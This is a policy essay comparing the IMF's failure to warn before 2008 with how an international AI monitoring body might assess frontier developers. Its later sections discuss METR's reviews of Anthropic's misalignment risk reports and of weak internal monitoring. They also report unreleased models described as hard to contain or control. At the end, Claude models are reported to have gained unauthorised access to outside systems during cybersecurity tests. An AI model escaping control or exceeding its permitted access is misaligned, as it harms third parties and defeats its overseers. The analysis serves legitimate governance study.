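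The main alternative to deference as an explanation for the silence about banks is that IMF economists sincerely saw little danger. Most thought that market discipline and self-regulation would keep large financial institutions out of serious trouble, and that rich countries' sophisticated markets needed little supervision. Economists who believed this had no alarming view to hide. Staff were about as optimistic in confidential Board sessions as in public, which supports this explanation, but only imperfectly, because Directors for the United States and the United Kingdom attended those sessions too.

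On balance, the evidence is stronger that power affected which countries the IMF examined closely, and how bluntly staff wrote about them, than that it shaped staff's views of American banks. Softened text can also have other causes, as in Switzerland, where staff spoke more frankly to officials than they wrote in the main report.

### Bias in the IMF's forecasts

Forecasts can provide evidence that does not rely on anyone's memory. In *The political economy of IMF forecasts*, Dreher, Marchesi and Vreeland (2008) compared the IMF's autumn forecasts for the following year with actual outcomes in up to 157 countries between 1999 and 2005. They measured each country's closeness to the United States by how often the two voted the same way in the United Nations General Assembly, on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), with an abstention counting as half.

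The effect was clearest in inflation forecasts before national elections, when a government would most like good news. In one set of estimates, an approaching election raised the forecast by 5.2 percentage points, relative to actual inflation, for the country that voted with the United States least. It lowered the forecast by 5.3 points for the country that voted with the United States most, but this second result narrowly failed even a lenient test of statistical significance. With a method better suited to short runs of data, both effects were in the same directions and passed the lenient test.

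Those figures are for the two extremes, and Kenya is a more ordinary case. It had a voting score of 0.21 and an upcoming election when the IMF forecast its inflation for 2002. Inflation turned out to be 2%, three points below the forecast. The model predicted an error of 2.7 points based on Kenya's voting and the election. France had a score of 0.54 and an upcoming election, and the IMF's forecast of its 2001 inflation was 0.7 points too low. The model predicted an error of 1.8 points, so the model overestimated the favour.

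The results for economic growth are less reliable. Countries that voted with the United States generally got more optimistic growth forecasts, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the method. Under the more conservative estimate, a country with a score of 0.5 would get a growth forecast about 0.7 points more optimistic than a country with a score of 0.2. The other estimate puts the difference at about six points, which is too large to believe. Leaving out countries with poor credit ratings changed the sign of that second estimate.

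The study found little evidence that the IMF flatters large economies because they are large. A country's size did not robustly predict bias, and a temporary seat on the UN Security Council made no difference. The model predicted a bias in favour of the United Kingdom, but the researchers found little sign of one. But they cite Aldenhoff's earlier finding that forecasts for the United States were more often too optimistic before American elections. Their own results are mainly evidence that the IMF favours friends of its largest shareholder.

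Some of the bias found in the IMF's inflation forecasts has nothing to do with powerful governments. Countries with fixed exchange rates got lower inflation forecasts than the facts justified, by about 0.65 points for each step on a five-point scale of rigidity. The IMF may have feared that a gloomy forecast would start a run on the currency, or it may have put too much faith in fixed rates. By one of the two methods, countries that owed a large share of the IMF's outstanding loans also got lower inflation forecasts. Such forecasts would help the IMF defend its lending decisions.

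Dreher and colleagues acknowledge that statistics of this kind cannot show whether anyone deliberately changed a particular forecast. IMF insiders had told them informally that staff adjust the model's results, but they can do so honestly. Forecasts also differ from warnings, because a missing warning about a large bank can do far more harm than a forecast that is a point too optimistic.

They end with an argument against trying to remove all political influence. Powerful states may support international institutions partly because they can influence them. If so, the alternative to a somewhat biased IMF might be no IMF, and reformers have to weigh the bias against everything else the institution does. This is a serious objection to assuming that governments will fund an AI body however harshly it treats them. It is a weaker reason to accept a body that never criticises its funders, because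 such a body could reassure other countries when it should warn them.

### China's place in the *Doing Business* ranking

The World Bank provides a better-documented case of a softened judgement. Its annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate irregularities in the data, and in September 2021 the firm described how China's position had changed before the 2018 edition was published.

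The draft ranked China 85th, down from 78th the year before. Chinese officials had complained repeatedly about their ranking, and the Bank was trying to persuade its members, including China, to give it more capital. According to WilmerHale, the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, and the office of its president, Jim Yong Kim, put pressure on staff. Staff went back over China's data and found changes that would raise its score. The Bank published a rank of 78th.

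Georgieva, who had become the IMF's Managing Director by the time of the investigation, disputed the findings. The IMF's Executive Board reviewed the matter and kept her in the post. The Bank stopped publishing *Doing Business*.

If WilmerHale was right, every part of the argument about deference was present in this case, though seven places in a business ranking matter much less than a missed financial crisis. The Bank wanted something from a powerful member, the member had made its displeasure known, and managers acted before it carried out any threat. The analysts had produced an unwelcome result and initially kept to it, so they needed protection from their own managers as well as from governments.

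### How an expected penalty raises the bar for a warning

An invented example shows how a small fear can make a large difference. Suppose that staff think there is a probability *p* that a danger is real. A correct warning brings a benefit *B*, and a false alarm has a cost *F*. A powerful member will also retaliate against any warning, correct or not, at a cost *R*. The expected value of warning is then *pB* − (1 − *p*)*F* − *R*. It is positive, and staff should warn, when

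*p* > (*F* + *R*) / (*B* + *F*).

Let *B* be 100 and *F* be 10. For a weak member that cannot retaliate, *R* is zero and the threshold is 10/110, or about 9%. For a powerful member with *R* at 30, the threshold is 40/110, or about 36%. Staff who believe that each country has a 20% chance of a crisis will therefore warn about the weak one and keep quiet about the powerful one, even though nobody has ordered them to.

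*R* is the penalty that staff expect, even if nobody has imposed or threatened one. A government that never applies overt pressure could therefore still get gentler treatment. A monitoring body can also lower *R* without changing the government's behaviour, if staff come to trust that their managers will support them.

The result depends on the assumption that the member retaliates after every warning. If it retaliated only against false alarms, the threshold would be 40/140, or about 29%, which is still three times the threshold for the weak member. If it retaliated after every warning and *R* were as large as *B*, staff would keep quiet even when they were certain of the danger.

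A correct warning about a large economy is worth more because trouble there spreads further, and this should lower the threshold for powerful members. In the example, *B* would have to rise from 100 to 430 to bring the threshold back down to 9%. An increase of that size is easy to imagine given the damage from the 2008 crisis. But the whole world benefits from a warning, while the economist who writes it and the managers who approve it bear much of the penalty. If they consider only the consequences for themselves, they will not give the warning just because it would benefit everyone else more.

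### What readers can learn from silence

Deference also reduces the value of every report without a warning. In another hypothetical case, a body reviews 1,000 countries or companies, 100 of which are in real danger. Staff detect 80 of the 100 and never raise a false alarm. The columns below differ only in how often staff report a danger they have found.

| | Staff report 90% of the dangers they detect | Staff report 20% |
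|---|---|---|
| Real dangers | 100 | 100 |
| Dangers detected | 80 | 80 |
| Warnings given | 72 | 16 |
| Dangers with no warning | 28 | 84 |
| All cases with no warning | 928 | 984 |
| Chance of danger when there is no warning | 3.0% | 8.5% |

An outsider should put the chance of danger at 10% before reading anything. The absence of a warning should lower that estimate to 3% if staff usually speak up, but only to 8.5% if they seldom do.

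The two columns could describe the same body's reports, the first on its weak members and the second on its powerful ones. Readers who assumed that the body was equally frank about everyone would then put the danger in a powerful member at 3% when it was 8.5%. They would be better off without the reports, because their estimate would have stayed at 10%, which is closer to the true figure.

Poor detection has the same effect as deference. If staff detected 20% of the dangers and reported 90% of those, the chance of danger when the body gave no warning would be about 8.4%, almost the same as for the deferential body.

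### Who the powerful members would be in AI

In an AI body, power would come less from votes than from control of the most capable models and the computers that train and run them. Both are much more concentrated than votes in the IMF, where the United States has about a sixth of the total. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI, which uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up, puts the American share of AI computing power since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, including chips that China makes itself.

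The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts the United States' share of computing power at 75% and China's at 15%. It counts only the 500 largest known computing clusters, which partly explains the difference. Smuggling also makes China's total uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that chips smuggled into the country through 2025 might account for roughly a third of its computing power. Even with these uncertainties, the United States clearly has more computing power than China.

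China has a larger share of models than of computing power. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models, those in China produced 35, and those in the rest of the world produced 13. A monitoring body that lost access to American developers could examine fewer than half of these models. If both countries withdrew, it could examine only about one in eight.

The United States has an even greater lead in data centres than in chips. It hosts 5,427 of them, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But the report also notes that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so Taiwan could slow down the whole industry. Taiwan would have less leverage over a monitoring body, which needs access to models more than it needs new chips.

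Companies would be powerful too, even without a seat or a vote. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of that year, up from 63% in early 2024. A developer that disliked a report could refuse to let the body test its next model, or could ask its home government to complain. Staff would have to weigh both risks before issuing a warning.

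An AI body would also differ from the IMF because two of the countries it most depends on would be rivals. This might help, because each would have a reason to defend frank criticism of the other. But the rivalry could also tempt staff to match every warning about an American developer with one about a Chinese developer, whatever the evidence, so that neither government could accuse them of bias.

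## Groupthink and intellectual capture

If a monitoring body's staff all mistakenly believe there is no danger, they will give no warning, even if they are willing to criticize a powerful government. Before 2008, most IMF economists saw little danger in American banks, so they had little reason to give a warning, whether or not they feared the US government.

### How a group comes to share a mistake

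Lamdany and colleagues use the psychologist Irving Janis's 1982 definition of groupthink. A group affected by it may argue fiercely about details, but nobody questions the group's basic assumptions. Other kinds of error can look like groupthink to outsiders.

| Source of the error | How the mistake survives | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Groupthink | Similar colleagues reason from the same assumptions and never test them | Someone with different assumptions whom the group has to answer |
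| Confirmation bias | People notice evidence that fits their expectations and overlook the rest | Writing down in advance what evidence would change the conclusion |
| Intellectual capture | Assessors adopt the views of those they assess, out of respect for their expertise | An analysis finished before the assessors hear those views |
| Error shared by a profession | Everyone with the usual training uses the same faulty theory | Methods from another field, or past cases that the theory cannot explain |

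Unlike groupthink, confirmation bias can mislead a person working alone. Replacing all the IMF's staff with other economists would not have removed an error shared by the whole profession. The evaluators found signs of all four at the IMF.

### Models with almost no banks

Most of the IMF's staff were macroeconomists, who study growth, inflation and employment across whole economies. They most respected dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models, which simulate how households and firms plan ahead and respond to random shocks. The versions then in use represented money and asset markets only very crudely. They could simulate a fall in house prices making households poorer and reducing their spending, but it was much harder to simulate a bank failing and cutting off credit to sound businesses. IMF staff likewise wrote about American and British house prices in terms of their effect on household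 wealth and spending.

In 2009, Olivier Blanchard, then the IMF's chief economist, admitted that until recently he had thought finance "of relatively little importance for economic fluctuations".

Simpler methods could have helped, such as comparing what households and banks owned with what they owed. IMF staff used this approach too little, and sometimes it misled them because they valued assets at bubble prices. A family with a $500,000 house and a $300,000 mortgage appears to have $200,000 of its own, but it has nothing if the house is really worth $300,000. Stress tests usually left out second-round effects, such as one bank's forced sales pushing down the value of what other banks hold.

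Economists outside the IMF had no good theory of how banks affect the wider economy either. The evaluation's outside advisers accepted this but did not think it excused the IMF, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office. They said the IMF should have more fully studied Japan, a rich country that had already had a serious financial crisis.

The IMF also employed financial experts who knew more about banks, but the advisers thought these experts had "second class status" beside the macroeconomists. Teams visiting the main financial centres did not always include the most experienced financial experts.

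### Agreement with the Federal Reserve

The IMF's views on the United States usually matched those of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. In 2007 IMF staff wrote that markets "have shown that they can and do self-correct" and praised the Federal Reserve for resisting calls for heavier regulation.

This agreement does not prove intellectual capture, because two institutions that hire similarly trained economists could easily reach the same view independently. The interviews are better evidence, since staff felt uncomfortable challenging rich countries on monetary policy and bank regulation when central banks had so many highly qualified economists and could see confidential data on banks. Lamdany and colleagues say only that this was "perhaps" intellectual capture, although their advisers called it "complete".

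Biagio Bossone, who wrote the background paper on Switzerland, went further in a VoxEU column giving his personal views. He argued that the United States had spread its ideas about finance through its cultural influence and through people moving between universities, business and government, and that the IMF was therefore part of a "global groupthink". This would explain why so many countries' officials agreed with the IMF, but it is hard to test. It also has to account for the critics, many of whom trained at the same American universities.

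### One expected crisis, and departments that worked apart

IMF staff saw a crash of the dollar as a possible crisis. Lamdany and colleagues suggest that confirmation bias made them overlook evidence of other dangers. When teams assessing rich countries' financial systems considered a global shock at all, they tested the effects of a disorderly fall in the dollar, which didn't show whether a bank could survive losses on American mortgages.

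The worry about the dollar was well founded. The United States was borrowing heavily from abroad, and IMF staff later concluded that this inflow of money had helped keep long-term interest rates low. Cheap borrowing raised house prices and led investors to buy riskier assets for higher returns. Staff therefore had part of the explanation for the coming crisis, but they did not connect it to the banks.

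IMF departments would have had to work together to make that connection, but staff seldom shared information or asked for advice outside their own units. The evaluators call this working in silos. "The Fund operates as little fiefdoms," one senior staff member said. In the October 2009 survey of one country department, only a fifth of respondents thought that staff learned enough from colleagues working on other countries. About 85% said that incentives discouraged work that compared countries.

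In 2005, the McDonough Report urged the IMF to overcome its "silo mentality." The IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director on the Independent Evaluation Office Report* (2014) still listed silos among recurring problems.

The IMF's internal reviews came too late to close these gaps. After the crisis, the IMF replaced long briefing papers with shorter notes that departments could discuss earlier. The evaluators also wanted the financial experts' department to approve reports on the largest economies. Staff objected in the IMF (2011) response that another layer of approval might increase the pressure to conform. Their worry is reasonable because the text that several departments can most easily approve is often the blandest.

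### What Rajan said at Jackson Hole

Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's chief economist, publicly challenged the common view two years before the crisis. On 27 August 2005, he addressed central bankers and economists at a Jackson Hole conference on the legacy of Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman. Rajan (2005), in *The Greenspan Era*, said that changes in finance had brought large benefits but might also have made a disaster more likely.

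His argument began with pay. Bank managers had once earned mostly fixed salaries, and reckless lending could frighten away their depositors. The managers of newer investment funds gained more from high returns than they lost from poor ones, so they had a reason to take risks. The easiest risks to hide were "tail" risks, which are small chances of a severe loss. For example, a manager can sell guarantees against a borrower's default, collect the fees and appear to beat the market for years, until the borrower defaults.

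Fund managers also had a reason to copy one another, because investors compared them with their rivals. In a boom, they might all buy the same overpriced assets and sell guarantees against a fall in price. Low interest rates made this worse by pushing managers to look for higher returns.

Rajan doubted that banks could steady the financial system, though many economists expected them to. When a bank sold a package of mortgages, it typically kept the part that would lose money first, then used the space freed on its books to take on more complicated risks. American banks' earnings had become more volatile over the previous twenty years, and by one measure banks in several rich countries were no further from default than before. Banks also relied increasingly on being able to trade at any time, so in a panic they might be unable to provide cash when everyone else needed it. Rajan thought the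 chance of a "catastrophic meltdown" was small but might be growing.

He suggested that supervisors watch hedge funds as well as banks, and be more alert to asset bubbles when interest rates were very low. Fund managers might also have to keep something like 10% of their pay in the funds they ran until a year after they left.

Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, replied at the same conference in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005), defending what he called "the Greenspan doctrine". According to this doctrine, new financial products made banks sturdier by letting them spread their risks, and private firms were generally quite effective at protecting themselves. Kohn's best evidence was the period from 2001 to 2003, when share prices fell sharply and defaults rose but lending continued. He also pointed out that Japan had relied on traditional banks and suffered the worst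 financial strains of any industrial economy. He expected fund managers' employers to discourage reckless bets.

Kohn's argument relied on evidence, but Rajan had already identified its weakness when he asked whether past shocks had hit the right places to test the system. A fall in share prices may do less harm than trouble in credit markets, which is where the crisis began two years later.

The IMF posted the speech on its website, and Rajan repeated his argument elsewhere. *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan, 2005) set it out at length that November, with a note that it did not necessarily represent the views of the IMF, its management or its Board. The IMF did not change its work programme in response.

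IMF staff gave Lamdany and colleagues several explanations for the failure to follow up on Rajan's warning. The most common was that staff thought such a crisis improbable because they saw financial markets as inherently stable. This is a poor reason for doing nothing, since Rajan had also called the crisis improbable but argued that its cost made it worth preparing for. Others said that staff resented Rajan taking the lead on finance. Lamdany and colleagues add that it was unclear who was supposed to follow up. These explanations could all be true, and none involves a government objecting.

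The speech was early and clear about how a crisis might happen, and it described its likelihood and severity in words. But Rajan said at the start that he was giving his personal views, so it was not a candid warning from the IMF. He named no vulnerable bank or country, and towards the end he described financial markets as "in extremely healthy shape".

Much like the fund managers in the speech, IMF staff had more to lose from being wrong alone than from being wrong with everyone else. Several senior staff members told the evaluators that strong dissent could "ruin one's career", while nobody was penalised for a conventional assessment that proved wrong.

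### Did nearly everyone miss the crisis?

IMF staff defended themselves by pointing out that most financial experts had missed the crisis too. Government officials were also forgiving, and one said, "Neither we nor the IMF staff exercised imagination."

Lamdany and colleagues list many earlier warnings, however. In 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an American regulator, called for closer oversight of derivatives traded privately between firms. Claudio Borio and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements argued in 2002 and 2003 that central banks should pay more attention to credit growth and asset prices. The FBI warned of an "epidemic" of mortgage fraud in 2004, and the economist Robert Shiller showed in 2005 how unusual the rise in house prices was. By mid-2006 the housing bubble was on the covers of American news magazines.

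Far fewer people explained how falling house prices could bring down the financial system. The investor Michael Burry saw in 2005 that a bubble built on subprime mortgages could not last. In 2006 the economist Nouriel Roubini examined which institutions held the mortgage risk and what would happen to them after a housing crash. The same year, Garry Schinasi, an IMF economist, warned that unregulated derivatives could lead to a "tsunami of credit".

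The evaluators compiled this list after the crisis, when they knew who had been right, and it leaves out people who predicted disasters that never came. It still shows that staff had serious arguments to report, though it does not prove that the IMF should have expected a crisis. IMF reports rarely mentioned outside analysts who saw growing risks in financial markets. The fact that most experts were wrong helps to excuse the IMF's forecast, but not its failure to tell readers that a minority disagreed and why.

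Tax Research UK, like IMF staff, disputed the groupthink diagnosis. In a blog post, *Neoliberal groupthink meant the IMF didn't see the crisis coming* (2011), it blamed neoliberal economics instead and asked why the evaluators did not simply say that it had failed. A widely taught doctrine explains why so many economists trusted markets, but not why doubts from the IMF's own chief economist and reviewers had so little effect. Groupthink explains that better, though career incentives and poor organisation also contributed.

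### What AI assessors might take for granted

The staff of an AI monitoring body could also share an assumption without noticing it. They might believe that AI will advance slowly enough for them to react, or that developers' safeguards will hold, much as IMF economists trusted market discipline. Or they might be too sure that a disaster is close.

Forecasts provide some evidence of complacency. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and most of what they promised within six months took six to 18. Todd had argued in 2025 that very advanced AI might arrive by 2030,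 but he found that his own estimates of what AI could do by the end of 2026, which assumed existing trends would continue, were also too low.

Forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, was 60%, and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 points too low. Cybersecurity is also one of the fields where underestimating AI could be most dangerous.

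These forecasts, however, are about what AI can do, not how much harm it will cause. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, treats an AI system's abilities as a source of risk rather than the risk itself. If an AI system can write malicious software, whether it causes damage also depends on who uses it and how well the targets are defended. An assessor who underestimates AI progress may look for dangers too late, but could still overestimate the harm.

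A monitoring body that hired mainly from the AI safety community could overstate the danger of AI, even if its staff argued freely. People who think AI is harmless seldom make a career of studying its dangers, so few of the staff would have started out as sceptics. The community is also fairly small, many of its members know one another, and a few foundations pay for much of their work.

The record only weakly supports this charge. Muehlhauser (2016), in a review of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, considered the view that people had repeatedly over-hyped AI. More recently, *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), published on the conservative website Townhall, reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who now warns of its dangers, had admitted errors in his predictions about jobs. He had expected AI to replace radiologists. But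 one scientist's mistake about employment reveals little about whether safety researchers exaggerate the risk of a catastrophe.

Critics of alarm may also share an assumption. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare their view, that AI will change the world much as earlier technologies did, with *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress. They explain why it is hard to find a middle ground, and why people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand the other. After a year without a disaster, one side might conclude that society is resilient and the other that the danger has not arrived yet. A monitoring body would do better to state what each side expects to see over the next year or two, and then report who was right, because averaging the two views would not resolve the disagreement.

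Even that would not settle how likely a catastrophe is. Insurers can check a model of flood risk against records of past floods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the catastrophes AI risk models are meant to anticipate have not happened. Waiting for one in order to test the models would defeat their purpose. Both complacency and alarm can therefore go uncorrected for longer in AI than in a field with frequent accidents.

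### Why political independence is not enough

Political independence protects staff from being penalised for their conclusions, but it does not make those conclusions correct. The Federal Reserve sets interest rates without needing government approval, yet Kohn defended the assumption that misled the IMF. An AI body with secure funding could make a similar mistake if all its experts had similar training, or had learned what they knew from the companies they were assessing.

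Adding more reviewers helps little when they all use the same method. Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of missing a real danger, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that five reviewers all miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that the method they all use cannot detect this danger. The chance that all five miss it rises to about 20%, and another five reviewers with the same method would barely reduce it. If the second five used a different method with its own, unrelated 20% chance of failure, the chance that all ten miss the danger would fall to about 4%.

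Jackson and colleagues similarly recommend using several risk models built on different assumptions. Assessors can be more confident if the models agree, and can trace any disagreement to the assumption responsible and report it to their readers. But the models must be independent, because a dozen models that all rely on Cybench scores could all be wrong for the same reason.

Few experts understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons, so researchers have tried using language models to simulate expert judgements. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the models producing the estimates are built in the same way as the systems being assessed. The models' answers also reflect their training data, so a monitoring body could consult a hundred simulated experts and get much the same opinion from each. Human experts with different training cost more, and protecting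 their right to dissent will help only if the body has hired people who disagree.

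## Information asymmetry in finance and in AI

Experts who are free to disagree still need evidence on which to base their views. Information asymmetry means that the party being assessed knows things about the risk that the assessor does not. A bank knows more about its loans than a visiting economist does, and a frontier developer knows more about its models than anyone outside the company.

IMF staff and their evaluators disagreed about how much missing data had mattered before 2008. Lamdany and colleagues called it "not a core reason" for the failure. If the same is true of AI, a scientific panel that reads published research could give most of the warnings governments need. Otherwise, the panel may miss serious dangers, however frank and open-minded its members are.

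### Three problems that can pass for missing data

An economist judging a bank may lack its loan records. Another may know enough to worry but keep quiet because the regulator has seen the records and seems unconcerned. A third may have the records but no theory of which numbers matter.

All three economists can later say that they lacked information, but access to the records would have helped only the one who didn't have them. The one who trusted the regulator needed the confidence to disagree, and the one who could not interpret the records needed a better method.

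### What IMF staff could already see

Much of the relevant data was available before the crisis. Lamdany and colleagues list credit growth, borrowing by financial firms, the spread of high-risk financial products and household finances, and conclude that staff ignored or misread much of this data. In confidential Board sessions between 2004 and 2008, staff flagged household debt about a dozen times and credit derivatives once. They had noticed that families were borrowing heavily but did not work out what that meant for the banks.

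In the July 2007 report on the United States, staff wrote that American banks' profits and capital were "high by international standards" and mistook this for a sign of health. Both figures look good in a boom because few borrowers have defaulted yet and the banks' assets are valued at inflated prices. More figures of this kind would only have reassured staff further.

The evaluators' most convincing argument is that staff praised securitisation for spreading risk despite having little data. Staff needed the same figures to know that the risk had spread safely as to know that it had not. If they thought the evidence was missing, they should have written that nobody could tell whether it had.

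The evaluators' comparison with emerging markets is weaker. The IMF warned some of these countries despite having poorer data on them, but those warnings were mostly about overheating, trade deficits, credit booms and debt, which show up in national statistics. Much of the danger in New York and London lay in contracts between financial firms, and national statistics reveal much less about these.

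The evaluators add that teams covering rich countries usually received the information they asked for. This proves little by itself, since teams ask only for what they expect to need. The evaluators were also unsure how staff would have used more data on individual banks, given how staff thought about finance at the time. IMF staff similarly conceded in 2009 that it was "not clear" that an FSAP, which the United States had declined, would have identified the subprime problem.

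### The trillion-dollar estimate

The *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2008, which contained the $1 trillion loss estimate, also said that some large financial institutions might be insolvent. Lehman Brothers failed five months later, so the officials who called the estimate alarmist had underestimated the danger, although the failure doesn't prove that the IMF's figure was accurate.

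The evaluators' argument that staff needed no additional access to produce it has a gap, because staff had more evidence by then. Banks had begun to publish their losses, and the market for mortgage securities had collapsed. In 2006, staff would have had to assume a fall in house prices and work out the consequences.

The estimate therefore shows that outsiders could roughly measure the danger from public information once they took it seriously, but not that they could have done so as confidently two years earlier. It also came after the losses had begun, which was too late for a candid warning about the build-up of risk.

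An AI body should expect the same charge of alarmism. Officials and companies with private data can dismiss an outside estimate as uninformed, and the outsiders cannot prove otherwise without seeing that data.

### Trusting whoever had the records

IMF staff could not see the regulators' confidential data on banks, and thought they would have lacked the resources to analyse it in depth even with access. They therefore relied largely on the regulators' own assessments.

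Staff thought similarly well of private firms. In 2006, they attributed the spread of unusual mortgages partly to lenders' "better data and more refined financial tools." They also described credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a security is to default, as "uniquely positioned" to assess complicated securities.

This trust overlaps with intellectual capture but is better justified, because someone who has read a bank's loan files usually does know more about those loans. However, the worst danger in 2008 was that many institutions would try to sell or borrow at the same moment, and regulators could not see that in any single bank's files. They had better data on each bank but not a much better view of the whole system.

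The IMF's reliance on regulators also misled its readers. A finance minister in another country might see that the Federal Reserve and the IMF both considered American banks sound and count this as two independent opinions, when the IMF was largely repeating the Federal Reserve's.

### What AI developers keep inside

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations released in July 2026, describes how developers design their own evaluations. A developer therefore decides what to test, how hard to test it and often what to publish. Before 2008, banks had some of the same freedom. UBS and Credit Suisse, for example, used their own models to run part of the IMF's stress tests.

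Outsiders know least about models that a company has built but not released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that the two American companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

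The sources are anonymous, so readers can't judge their positions or motives. But there are many of them, and the companies' replies did not contradict them. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Outsiders can also see some of what these models do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

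An international body could not base a candid warning on the Axios story. It could name the two companies, but even with careful reading it could not work out which model was dangerous, what the model had done or how likely serious harm was.

Even the developers' own reports go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to 15 July, including one the company used only internally. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that readers have to presume the company has not silently left out the worst.

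### What METR saw that the public did not

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic has shown it material withheld from the public, so its reviews are a direct test of whether such access changes an assessor's conclusions.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* was based on the internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident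 that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a sceptical reader of the public report could not have known about those examples. The finding that data was not a core problem therefore does not apply well to AI, at least for questions about how well a company's safeguards work.

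This is still modest evidence. The reviewers describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and relied entirely on Anthropic's own document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

Another example is how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which could become dangerous if AI systems improved their successors faster than people could check them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's report said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

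The public wording was accurate but sounded more reassuring than the private estimate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

### More access, more redactions

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff members nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and office space. Anthropic cannot veto their published risk analysis, but it kept the right to remove confidential information, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

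Anthropic used that right heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that the company had redacted a majority of the evidence the assessors found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research might help rivals do the same. But the public still has to trust METR on much of the assessment.

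Earlier in the year, METR had assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The contrast suggests a trade-off, because an assessor who sees more of a company's work will also see more that the company has good reason to hide.

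METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An international body could easily adopt the same rule, and readers would then know when a reassuring conclusion depended on evidence they could not check.

METR also reports that, even with access, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. This lack of a reliable way to interpret data is a worse problem in AI than it was in banking. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving personal views, argues that companies' safety claims are mostly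 too vague for anyone to verify or disprove.

Cotra therefore wants investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Scientists outside the industry could then reach their own conclusions and tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that companies will insist on some redactions.

Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. METR has nonetheless criticised Anthropic, writing in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it did not think the company's February report "adequately supports its conclusion". A body can make this kind of criticism without proving that a danger exists. Before 2008, the IMF could similarly have said that it had not seen enough to call American banks safe.

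### When the developer does not know either

Developers have missed serious problems in their own records, so the side with more information does not always have the answer. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff found that set in August while collecting material to share with METR, and it contained a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

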